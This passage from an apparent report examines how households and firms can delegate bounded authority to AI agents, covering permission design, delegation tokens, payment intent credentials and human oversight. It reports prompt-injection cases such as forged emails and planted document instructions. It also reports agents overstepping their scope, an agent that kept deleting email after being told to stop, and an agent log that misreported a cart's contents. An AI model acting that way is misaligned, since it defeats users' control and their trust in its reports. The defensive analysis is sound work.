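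Sometimes the policy sentence itself is ambiguous. In the same paper, two people independently labelled the type of rule that each policy sentence expressed. Their agreement score was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high, but a better translator can't remove the remaining disagreement, because it comes from the original wording.

### Permissions predicted from past choices

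Software could also learn from users' earlier answers, so that they don't have to write anything. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with requests to share personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 people in the United States through an online research panel and removed two for invalid responses. The participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant and answered 20 permission questions each. They could share the data always, share it once, refuse it once or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not need.

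The researchers then gave a language model each person's background, some of their earlier answers, and predictions based on people who had answered similarly. The model predicted 85.1% of the remaining answers correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it was highly confident, but it was highly confident on only 25.9% of requests, and the user would have to decide the rest.

About 69% of the answers in the data were permissions to share, so a program that always allowed sharing would have been right 69% of the time. With no past answers, the model was right slightly less often, 66.9% of the time, though it correctly predicted most of the refusals. Adding the user's answers to between one and four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%, so most of the benefit comes from knowing the particular user.

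The test also left out many of the difficult cases. Wu and colleagues scored the model only on "always" and "never" answers, which participants gave less than half the time. In the other cases, participants wanted the assistant to ask again, and it's unclear what a correct prediction would be.

Accuracy was 84.3% for shopping requests but fell to 59.1% for payment details, mostly because the model refused to share details that people would have allowed. A grocery agent with that weakness would keep interrupting the family at the checkout, which is irritating but fairly safe. It is more worrying that, across all requests, the model would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to keep private.

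A model that learns from people also learns their mistakes. Nearly all participants (97%) shared something unnecessary at least once. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time.

People give an agent fewer permissions when they see it make mistakes. The proportion of participants who never chose "always share" was 17.2% when the assistant asked only for necessary data, and 25.6% when it asked for unnecessary data as well. Part of this increase may be because participants had fewer questions of the second kind, and so fewer chances to choose "always share". But the proportion who didn't choose "never share" at all fell from 32% to 21.2% despite the fewer chances, which suggests that people really had become more careful. Predictions based on the months before an error could therefore be too permissive just after it,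 when the user most wants the agent to hold back.

### What the agent may do and what the user asked for

A user's repeated approvals may not reflect a preference. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third of those 107 said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth said they approved them by default. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to assume that a user who repeatedly approves requests wants the same answer in future, because the approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline.

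The interviews also show that an agent can respect every permission and still do more than its user wanted. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited a project's introductory document. Neither agent necessarily broke a rule. Similarly, a grocery agent could keep to an $80 limit at an approved shop but spend it all on sparkling water, leaving the family with nothing for dinner.

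Narrower permissions allow fewer actions that the user didn't ask for, but any permission broad enough to be useful still allows some unwanted ones. The household therefore needs to write down the purpose of the task as well as its limits.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One practitioner turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while fixing a program. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. Suppose a parent refuses a $95 order of party food, and the agent places a $50 order on Sunday and a $45 order on Monday, when a new week's allowance begins. This is a good solution if the parent objected only to breaking the weekly limit, but it ignores the refusal if the parent thought $95 was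 too much for a party.

The survey respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and they described their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general, let alone for families. Of the respondents, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. It's unclear how many would use it, given that 31 of the 35 people in Yan's rule-setting group chose "ask" for at least three of the four categories.

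### The grocery permission, written twice

Here is the household's authority as most people might write it:

*Read our mail and reorder groceries from our two shops, up to $80 a week, for three months.*

The sentence sets an amount and a duration, but it leaves at least three ordinary actions undecided:

- **Paying for delivery.** The basket costs $78 and delivery costs $6. The groceries are within the limit and the payment isn't.
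- **Joining a delivery scheme.** One shop offers a free month of unlimited delivery, followed by a charge of $12 a month. Joining would save money this week, but it isn't clearly part of reordering groceries.
- **Reading an airline's email.** The mailbox contains a booking that shows the family will be away next week. Reading it could prevent a wasted order, but the family may have meant the agent to read only mail about groceries.

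A more explicit version might look like this:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep a family of four supplied with its usual food and household goods. |
| Shops | Use only our existing accounts at the two named shops. Open no new accounts and join no memberships, trials or subscriptions. |
| Products | Buy items we have bought there in the past six months, or items that either parent requests. Never buy alcohol, medicine or gift cards. |
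| Amount | Spend at most $80 from Monday to Sunday across both shops, including delivery, tax and tips. Unspent money does not carry over. |
| Data | Read only order and delivery messages from the two shops, and messages from either parent with "groceries" in the subject line. Do not send, forward or delete mail. Keep only the items, prices and dates. |
| Delivery | Deliver only to our home address. |
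| Dates | Start on 12 October 2026 and stop after 10 January 2027. Do not renew without asking. |
| Exceptions | If an item is out of stock, buy another size or brand for up to $2 more, or leave it out. Place no order in a week that we mark as "away". |
| Everything else | Ask a parent. If nobody answers, do not act. |
| Changes | Accept changes to these rules only through the agent's settings, never by email. |

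Under these rules, the agent must remove something from the $78 basket, decline the delivery scheme and leave the airline's email unread. Because the agent doesn't read that email, the parents now have to mark the week as "away" themselves. That seems worthwhile, because it keeps the agent out of the rest of their mail. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 58.9% said they would never let an agent see email or other personal information.

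The rule about changes protects against prompt injection. Without it, a stranger who forged a parent's address could raise the $80 limit or redirect a delivery with one message. A forged message could still add something to the shopping list, but the worst result would be an unwanted item within that limit.

Software can check the amount, shops, address and dates exactly, but the agent has to use judgment to decide what counts as "usual food" or a suitable substitute. The household could make these rules stricter by listing every permitted product, but then the agent would have to ask whenever a manufacturer changed a packet size.

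The software may not apply the written rules. Four of the five commercial agents in Michael and Roesner's review offered only fixed menus for setting permissions, and those menus can't express most of the rules in this table. The household might have to type the rules as instructions and hope that the agent follows them. Yan recalls that the researcher whose agent deleted her email had told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. The most important limits, such as the $80 limit, need to be enforced outside the agent as well.

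### Changing a permission later

Under a three-month grant, being able to edit a rule can matter as much as writing it well. No family will get all ten rows right on the first day, and in November they may need $120 of food for a birthday party, or one of the shops may close.

Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 research systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. Two of those six allowed changes only between sessions, which is little help if an agent runs in one session for weeks. Another two systems update their rules based on what the user allows or denies, but the user can't prevent or reverse the update. One likely reason so few systems support changes is that researchers tend to test them on tasks too short for users to change their minds.

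Commercial agents do better, since most let users return to a menu and change their choices. But Michael and Roesner found a serious exception in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. They could find no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again if reopened. As far as they could tell, users could permanently remove the access only through the computer's own security settings, where available, or by uninstalling the app. They examined the product in the early summer of 2026, and such products change quickly.

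Removing a permission may also fail to remove access when permissions overlap. In *AC4A*, two permissions can cover the same data, and removing one leaves the access in place if the other still allows it, so the user has to keep track of the overlap. The grocery household could create the same problem by adding a $120 rule for the party instead of editing the $80 one. If the new rule has no end date, the agent may go on spending up to $120 a week after the party. Temporary exceptions should therefore expire automatically, and the settings page should show the total the agent may spend this week under all the rules combined.

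Users can test whether a permission has been withdrawn, as Michael and Roesner did, by asking the agent to repeat a task it should no longer be able to do. After removing one of the shops, a parent could ask the agent to order a carton of milk from it. If the milk arrives, the permission is still active, even if the menu shows it as removed.

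## Enforcing the limits with credentials and payment tokens

If a household removes a shop from the agent's settings, the agent can still order milk there unless something outside the agent refuses the order. An agent can misread a rule, lose track of it during a long task, or follow an instruction that a stranger planted in an email. The mail provider, the shops and the card company can refuse a request regardless of what the agent has concluded, but they first need to know that an agent is making it and what the household allowed.

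### The trouble with a shared password

The quickest way to connect an agent to a shop is to give the agent the family's password. The shop then treats the agent as a signed-in customer and lets it change the delivery address, join a membership scheme or spend $400 on the saved card. The shop can't apply the $80 limit because it hasn't been told about it. *Overlaying Governance* calls this full delegation and equates it with impersonation.

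Every rule in the household's table then becomes a request that the agent might not follow. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) raises a similar objection to typing a card number and a budget into an agent's prompt, because the budget holds only if the model behaves reliably and nobody tricks it.

A password is also awkward to take back. The parents have to change it and then enter the new one on every phone and laptop in the house, and a hijacked agent could change it first.

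### What an access token does instead

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets one service use an account held at another without the user's password. South and colleagues give the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The standard was designed to let access continue while the user is offline, so it suits standing authority well.

To connect the grocery agent to the family's mailbox, OAuth works roughly like this:

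1. The agent's software sends a parent to the mail provider's own sign-in page, with a request to read mail.
2. The parent signs in there, so the agent never sees the password, and looks at what the agent is asking for.
3. If the parent agrees, the provider issues an access token that records the consent, its scope and how long it lasts.
4. The agent presents the token with each request. The mail server hands over messages but refuses to send or delete any, because the scope covers only reading.

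The refusal in the last step doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. Even if a forged email persuaded the agent to forward the family's bank statements, the mail server would refuse to send them. But the agent could still use another route, such as the delivery notes on an order, to leak what it had read.

A token can only be as narrow as the choices the provider offers. If the narrowest option is "read all mail", the token can't enforce the household's rule about reading only order messages, and the household has to rely on the agent to follow it. The parents could avoid this by having both shops write to a separate address and connecting the agent only to that mailbox.

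### Checking the user, the agent and the permission

South and colleagues wanted a service to learn more than OAuth normally reveals: that the visitor is an AI agent, which person it acts for, and what that person has allowed. Their proposal of January 2025 builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension that handles sign-in. A parent first signs in to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's identities to other sites. The parent then registers the agent with that provider, a step the agent's maker could automate, and signs a token delegating the task. This gives the agent three linked tokens:

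| Token | What a shop learns from it | In the grocery case |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who the principal is | A named parent |
| Agent-ID token | Which agent is acting, and possibly its abilities and weaknesses | This household's copy of the agent |
| Delegation token | What the agent may do, and until when | Order groceries, up to $80 a week, until 10 January 2027 |

When the agent places an order, the shop checks the parent's digital signature on the delegation token. Only someone with the parent's secret key can produce that signature. The delegation token can also contain hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents of the other two tokens. If someone paired the parent's permission with a different agent, the codes wouldn't match. The shop can ask the OpenID provider whether the other two tokens are genuine. It then checks the expiry date, whether the parent has revoked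 the permission, and whether the order is within the scope.

Information about an agent's weaknesses could matter more in medicine than when buying groceries. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read text but can't process video. It logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials and produces a diagnosis without using a specialist's video assessment. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have prompted a person to review the recording.

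South and colleagues recommend defining an agent's scope with strict rules about resources, such as accounts, folders and websites, and using plain-language instructions only as additional guidance. Such rules still hold when someone has tricked the agent. They protect a mailbox better than they protect purchases, because an agent that buys groceries needs access to the checkout, and that access also lets it buy the wrong ones.

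South and colleagues acknowledge that the design has drawbacks. The user may have to sign in separately for each service the agent will use. The OpenID provider can see which services the agent visits, and that list adds up to a detailed record of a family's life. The services also have to enforce the limits. If a shop ignored the delegation token, the household would be no better off than with a password.

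South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative to OpenID Connect. These are signed statements that an agent can show directly to a shop. The shop does not have to ask a central provider each time, and the agent can reveal only the facts the shop needs. However, OpenID Connect has better-tested tools for renewing and revoking permissions, so they expect a mixture of the two to be the most practical.

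Standards bodies have since taken up parts of the problem. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards, announced work on three subjects: user instructions that others can verify, proof that an agent acts for a particular user within set limits, and delegated payments. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group on authentication, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the one on payments. The three subjects closely match what South and colleagues asked for, but the work was only starting when FIDO announced it. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools, already requires OAuth 2.1. *Overlaying Governance* notes that this newer version of OAuth handles delegation and scope the same way as 2.0.

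### When one agent hires another

Suppose the grocery agent creates a helper agent to compare prices. The helper needs access to the shopping list and the two shops' websites, but not to the mailbox or the card. If the grocery agent passed on its own tokens, the helper could also read the mail and place orders.

A helper with more authority than the agent that created it would be worse still, because it would make every limit easy to escape. An agent that may not send mail could create a helper that may, and ask it to send the message. The authority in a chain should therefore stay the same or shrink at every step:

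S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …

Here S₀ is what the parent may do, S₁ is what the grocery agent may do, S₂ is what its helper may do, and ⊇ means "contains". Engineers call this narrowing "attenuation".

The rule isn't quite enough to limit spending. If the grocery agent creates two helpers and lets each spend $80 a week, neither has more authority than the grocery agent, but together they can spend $160. A spending limit has to apply to the whole chain, with one running total.

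South and colleagues propose that agents negotiate scope in words and then write it down. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes what the user has authorised. The accounting agent replies with a precise interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. This leaves a useful record, but the limit still depends on how accurately the accounting agent interprets the request and how carefully the approver checks that interpretation.

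In *Overlaying Governance*, separate software decides. It keeps a live map of who has delegated what to whom and consults it before every action. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about how an organisation writes its rules, the software will let agent a perform action r on resource o only if there is a person u for whom

P(u, r, o) ∧ (u →⁺ a) ∧ C(a, o)

The software allows an action only if the person is permitted to perform it themselves, an unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from the person to the agent, and the agent is currently working in a context that covers the resource.

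In the paper's office example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives one agent permission to read documents and another agent permission to change code. One document contains a planted instruction to push the project's code to the live system. The instruction may fool the reading agent, but that agent has no permission to touch the code, so the attempt fails.

That protection is limited, because the reading agent may pass the planted instruction back in its summary. The planning agent may then believe it and ask the coding agent to act, and every link in that chain would be valid. A household faces the same danger if its price-comparing helper passes on a false claim that a shop has moved to a new website. Fixed limits matter most on the top agent because it decides what the others receive.

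Users can also restrict delegation itself. A depth limit of zero prevents an agent from passing on any authority, while a limit of one lets it delegate to helpers that can't delegate further. Zero is the sensible starting point for a household that hasn't thought about helpers. Users can also require several people to approve a delegation, so that both parents would have to agree before an agent gained access to the card.

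A complete record of the chain proves which person the authority came from, which agents passed it on and what limits applied at each step. The parents can use it to see whether the grocery agent or its helper placed a bad order. The record can't prove that the parent understood the permission or that the purchase was a good idea.

Speed doesn't appear to be an obstacle. *Overlaying Governance* tested its method on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships. In the largest Drive test, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, around 30% longer than without the agent rules. A few slow checks pushed the average to more than twice what it was without the rules, though a shopper would hardly notice either delay. The tests measured performance and didn't include attempts to break the protection.

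The method is easier for a company to use than for a family because it assumes that every action passes through the checking software and that this software sits within one trusted system. A family's mailbox, shops and card belong to different companies, none of which can see the whole chain. The paper also leaves each organisation to define which of two scopes is narrower. That is simple for a document inside a folder, but it is less obvious whether choosing a substitute brand is narrower than choosing a delivery time.

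### What stops when the permission ends

An expiry date is the easiest protection to use, because it works even if everyone forgets about the agent. Revocation works only if someone requests it and the change reaches the services the agent uses.

Some services look up whether a token is still valid each time an agent presents it. Others check only the signature and expiry date, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires. If the household's token lasted three months and the parents revoked it after the first week, a shop that didn't look up the token could accept orders for another twelve weeks. If the token lasted an hour and needed renewal, the agent could keep ordering for an hour at most.

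Live checks like those in *Overlaying Governance* would end access faster. When the parent deletes the delegation, the grocery agent loses access at its next request, as does any helper whose authority came only through that delegation. If the other parent had separately given the agent permission, it would keep its access.

Even prompt revocation reaches only future requests that somebody checks:

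| What the parents want to stop | What revoking the agent's token does | What else they may have to do |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | Stops them at once, or when the token expires | Choose short-lived tokens at the start |
| A helper agent | Stops it only if its access depends on the original permission | Revoke the helper's own token |
| A saved session in a browser | May leave it signed in | Sign out of all devices on the shop's website |
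| Use of copied mail or shopping history | Nothing | Ask the agent's provider to delete the copies |
| An order already placed | Nothing | Cancel it before the shop's deadline |

The copied data is the hardest to deal with because the parents can't see whether the provider has deleted it, which is a good reason for the household's rule that the agent keep only items, prices and dates. If the agent has signed up for something that renews, such as a delivery scheme, the parents also have to cancel it with the shop, which may have separate authority to charge the card.

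A law firm's guide on Mondaq advises companies to let users easily narrow or withdraw an agent's authority, and to apply the change before the next transaction goes through. This is a demanding standard for a service that places orders overnight, but a slower one would let through orders the parents had already forbidden.

### Turning an instruction into a payment credential

A card number has the same weakness as a password, because an agent that holds it can try to spend any amount at any shop. Payment companies are therefore designing credentials that work only for purchases the customer has authorised. Each design starts with an intent record, an authenticated record of what the customer allowed the agent to buy, made before the purchase.

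The documentation for AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, notes that payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says these systems also offer little support for lasting consent that software can read, or for evidence of what a user wanted.

AP2 supplies that evidence in signed statements called mandates. *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained*, a guide by the payments vendor Eco, describes the process when the user is present. The agent sends a signed payment mandate to a credential provider, which verifies it and returns a credential for that payment. The agent gives the credential to the shop with a second mandate covering the checkout. The shop confirms that the checkout matches the one it created, takes the payment and issues receipts that either side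 can use in a dispute.

The grocery agent would need AP2's other mode, because nobody is present when it orders. Google added this mode, called "Human Not Present" payments, in version 0.2, and gave the example of buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale. The user signs open mandates in advance. According to Eco, these contain constraints, such as allowed shops and acceptable items, instead of a finished basket. The user's signature therefore proves consent to a range of purchases, most of which the user won't see beforehand.

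Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance. Mastercard contributed a related design called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. The design links a customer's identity, instruction and resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. Such a record could reveal a lot about a family, so the design shows each company only the details it needs for a purpose such as settling a dispute. When the customer is absent, the design also gives the shop enough information to decide whether to ask for confirmation first.

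According to the law firm's guide on Mondaq, Visa requires companies that let users place orders through agents to register with it, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records of each transaction. This puts most of the work on the agent's provider, so a user would have to trust that the provider turned "groceries, $80 a week" into the right controls, much as when software turns plain-language instructions into rules.

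American Express, which both issues cards and runs a payment network, published its Intent Intelligence framework on 13 October 2026. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* sets out four stages:

1. The system captures the customer's instructions and constraints, such as the shop and the maximum budget. The customer confirms their identity and approves the result.
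2. The system creates a unique number for that intent and a token that represents its main constraints.
3. The agent's side exchanges the token for a digital payment credential, which the agent uses at the checkout in place of the card number. The approved intent sets the credential's limits.
4. The number and the token stay with the purchase, so that companies can check it against the approval and use them in decisions about fraud and disputes.

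American Express stresses that the card issuer learns the customer's intent before the agent buys anything. AP2 also checks a mandate before releasing a credential, so the main novelty may be that the issuer sees the intent this early. A check at this point is useful because the issuer can refuse to create a credential at all. An earlier engineering post, American Express' *Building Trust in AI-Powered Transactions* (2026), describes checking at this point whether the intent is still valid and whether the purchase meets the intent's constraints.

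Customers can set fairly elaborate constraints. *American Express* (2026), a German trade report from etailment, describes maximum amounts, expiry dates, preferred merchants and instructions to buy only when a product is back in stock. Customers can also make one purchase depend on another, so that an agent buys travel insurance only after it has booked the flights.

ABC Money reports that American Express confirmed the framework had no live integrations when it came out, so no real customers had used it. The company also said it hadn't yet seen a rise in disputes linked to purchases by agents, according to Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026). The framework is therefore a precaution against a problem of unknown size, and nobody can yet say how many bad purchases it would prevent.

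The schemes will also have to work together, or the household might need a different agent for each card. Kaushik warns of incompatible payment models that define terms and handle security differently. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, is developing a common way for shops, issuers and networks to learn what a consumer authorised, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported on 2 October. EMVCo has released a draft and asked for feedback.

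### Three grocery orders

Suppose the household's card company, shops and agent all supported an intent record. Most of the rules in the household's table could go into a test that software can run:

allow = (shop ∈ {A, B}) ∧ (spent + total ≤ $80) ∧ (start ≤ date ≤ end) ∧ (address = home) ∧ (items ⊆ permitted)

"Spent" is what the agent has already spent since Monday, and the last condition means every item in the basket is on the permitted list.

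The first order is the usual $63 of groceries from shop A. The agent has spent nothing else that week, so the order passes every part of the test. The card company issues a credential for up to $63 at shop A, the shop charges it, and the record and receipt match.

The second order comes to $480 because the agent misread a request and ordered whole cases of everything, including 48 tins of tomatoes. The order fails the spending test, so the card company issues no credential and the shop cannot charge for it, even if the agent has not detected its mistake.

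If the agent then split the order into six baskets of $80, only a running total would stop the last five. The card company is best placed to keep that total, because shop A can't see what the agent has spent at shop B.

The third order is the difficult one. The family buys both ordinary and lactose-free milk because one child can't digest the ordinary kind. A parent writes "more milk, please", meaning lactose-free, and the agent adds four cartons of ordinary milk to a $63 order.

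| Test | Usual $63 order | $480 order | $63 order with the wrong milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted shop | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Weekly total | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Date and address | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Permitted items | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Result | Goes through | Stopped | Goes through |

Both kinds of milk are on the permitted list, so the software wouldn't block either one. The intent record would correctly show that the agent had stayed within its permission, but that wouldn't help the child. The records would be more useful if the agent had ordered the right milk and the shop had packed the wrong one, because the order and the delivery would differ.

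The item test may be harder to run than the others because an ordinary card payment gives the issuer the merchant and the amount, but not necessarily a list of items. American Express plans to supply those details through a service called Cart Context. Its *The next generation of commerce* listed the service as still under development in spring 2026. In the company's example of a blocked purchase, as reported by Infobae, a user asks for white Nike shoes in size 9 and the agent mistakenly sends the order to Adidas. Checking the merchant's name would catch that error without Cart Context, but it would miss an order for Nikes in size 8.

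These credentials therefore protect users better against overspending than against wrong purchases. Both worries are common. In a survey of 1,000 US adults published in August by the payments company NMI, 60% worried that a shopping agent would spend more than they intended, and 58% that it would buy the wrong item, size, colour or brand, according to etailment. A limit on the credential can almost completely address the worry about overspending, but avoiding a wrong purchase depends on how exactly the user described the item and whether anyone checks the basket.

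### Why software can't verify "the best one"

The parents could prevent the milk mistake by listing only the lactose-free kind. An instruction to buy "the best olive oil" can't be fixed this way, because the words don't identify a set of acceptable bottles. Two careful people could read the same receipt and disagree about whether the agent had followed the instruction, and software can't determine that by checking a signature.

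American Express recognises the difficulty in the terms of its planned cover for agent errors, which may exclude claims where the customer's intent is "subjective or non-verifiable". Its examples are "best" and "really nice". Laurence Booth, chief executive of the payments group Trust Payments and a former American Express employee, told ABC Money that a request for a specific product at a specific price is relatively clear, while "good value" is much more subjective.

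A user can replace the vague word with a measurable one. If the instruction is "the cheapest one-litre bottle of extra virgin olive oil at either shop when you order", a machine can check whether the purchase complied, provided that somebody saves both shops' prices at that moment. But this is slightly different from what the household wanted, and it may lead to a worse purchase, since the cheapest bottle could taste awful.

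A list of measurable conditions can still leave out something everyone would assume. The guide on Mondaq gives the hypothetical example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's specifications but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. Software could easily have enforced a two-hour minimum between flights if the traveller had thought to ask for it.

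## Supervising an agent that works unattended

A parent who looked at the $63 basket before the agent paid would have noticed the ordinary milk, even though the order passed every software test. But checking every basket would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save. Checking less often or later takes less effort but prevents fewer harms.

### Four times to look

A principal can approve each action, approve a plan for the whole job, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review a log afterwards. Many people mix these methods. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' oversight varied with risk, trust and time pressure.

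| Form of supervision | What a parent sees | Harm it can still prevent | Harm it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | "Place this $63 order at shop A?" | A wrong payment, message or deletion | Harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps |
| Approve a plan | "Buy these 14 items at the cheaper shop, for Thursday" | A bad goal or method, such as a delivery while the family is away | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
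| Watch and interrupt | The agent filling the basket | The rest of a job that is visibly going wrong | Anything too quick to stop, or that happens while nobody is watching |
| Review a log | Last week's orders | A repeat of the mistake, and sometimes the loss, if the shop gives a refund | The first mistake, if nobody can undo it |

A user who reviews every action may still approve a harmful one, because the request may leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file has an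 ordinary name. Similarly, a parent might let a grocery agent add a delivery note without realising that the note contains the family's holiday dates, copied from an email.

The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge six harmless and six unsafe requests each. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a brief description of the next action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. They approved 32.5%, but their median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. A third display organised the same facts around what the action would accomplish, and its users approved 24.2% in a median of 33 seconds. That looks better than the second display, but each display had only 20 users, and the difference could be due to chance.

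An approval step can also let the person correct the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The user can confirm an action or take back control to change its details. A parent reviewing the milk order would probably rather swap four cartons than reject the whole basket.

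Approving a plan takes one decision instead of many, but the agent may not follow the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A parent who approves an agent's plan to "buy the usual milk" can easily make the same assumption.

When a person supervises an agent by watching it, doing nothing counts as consent. In the experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants approved an agent's actions by letting a playback continue and skipped the ones they disagreed with. A person who stops paying attention therefore approves everything. Watching is also a poor fit for standing authority, because a household won't stay awake to watch an agent order groceries overnight.

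An agent's log can be inaccurate. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants used an agent to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart. One participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The household should therefore check the shop's receipt, which doesn't depend on the agent's account.

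### What a 93% acceptance rate can hide

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company warns of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many permission prompts, much as they learned to click through browser warnings. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also regards approval fatigue as a core weakness.

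The 93% acceptance rate fits that explanation, but it would also fit careful users whose agent rarely asks for anything unreasonable. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 deserve a refusal. A careful user who refuses exactly those 70 has a 93% acceptance rate, but so does a careless user who refuses 70 at random and stops only about five of the bad ones.

The rate depends on how often the agent makes bad requests as well as on how the user responds to them:

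acceptance rate = (share harmless × approval of harmless) + (share unsafe × approval of unsafe)

With the conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 91.7% of harmless requests and 55% of unsafe ones. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the overall acceptance rate was about 73%. If only 2% had been unsafe and people had behaved the same way, the rate would have been:

(0.98 × 0.917) + (0.02 × 0.55) ≈ 0.91

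Users who accept 91% of requests could therefore be letting through more than half of the dangerous ones. To find out whether Claude Code's users are careless, Anthropic would need to know how many requests those users accepted but should have refused.

The 93% also doesn't show whether people become less careful as requests pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, and in its simulation extra oversight helps only up to a point. But the paper assumes the shape of the fatigue curve, and its authors know of no curve measured on people reviewing agents' actions. With a measured curve, a household could work out how many alerts a week are too many.

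### Do experienced users supervise differently or less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

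Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If they had stopped monitoring the agent, interruptions should have become rarer.

Mitchell and colleagues are much more pessimistic about oversight in general. They argue that people who supervise automated systems for long periods lose the attention and skill they need to do it well. On this view, more auto-approval could mean users have stopped supervising closely, even if they still interrupt sometimes.

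More interruptions don't necessarily mean more supervision. A user who sees permission prompts can stop a bad action by refusing it, but after turning the prompts off, they have to interrupt the agent instead. Interruptions could rise even if the user stops fewer bad actions. People also interrupt for other reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% came when users had received enough help to continue on their own.

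The most experienced users may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The study's figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that these users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some new users approve each action only because that is the default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps alone.

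The pessimistic reading has gaps too. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiment. Some of their evidence comes from tasks other than supervising agents, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise. That is a fair distinction, but it doesn't show how much attention people lose.

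Fewer interventions can also mean the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

To separate the two readings, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and know which of the agent's actions were wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several useful measures, including planted errors, and the timing of interruptions would also help:

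| Measure | If oversight changes form | If attention declines |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors planted in the agent's work | Experienced users catch as many as before, or more | They catch fewer |
| Timing of interruptions | Soon after the agent goes wrong | Only after an obvious failure |
| Review time | Longer for risky or complex work | Short for everything |
| Requests for more evidence | More frequent when the stakes are high | Rare at any stakes |

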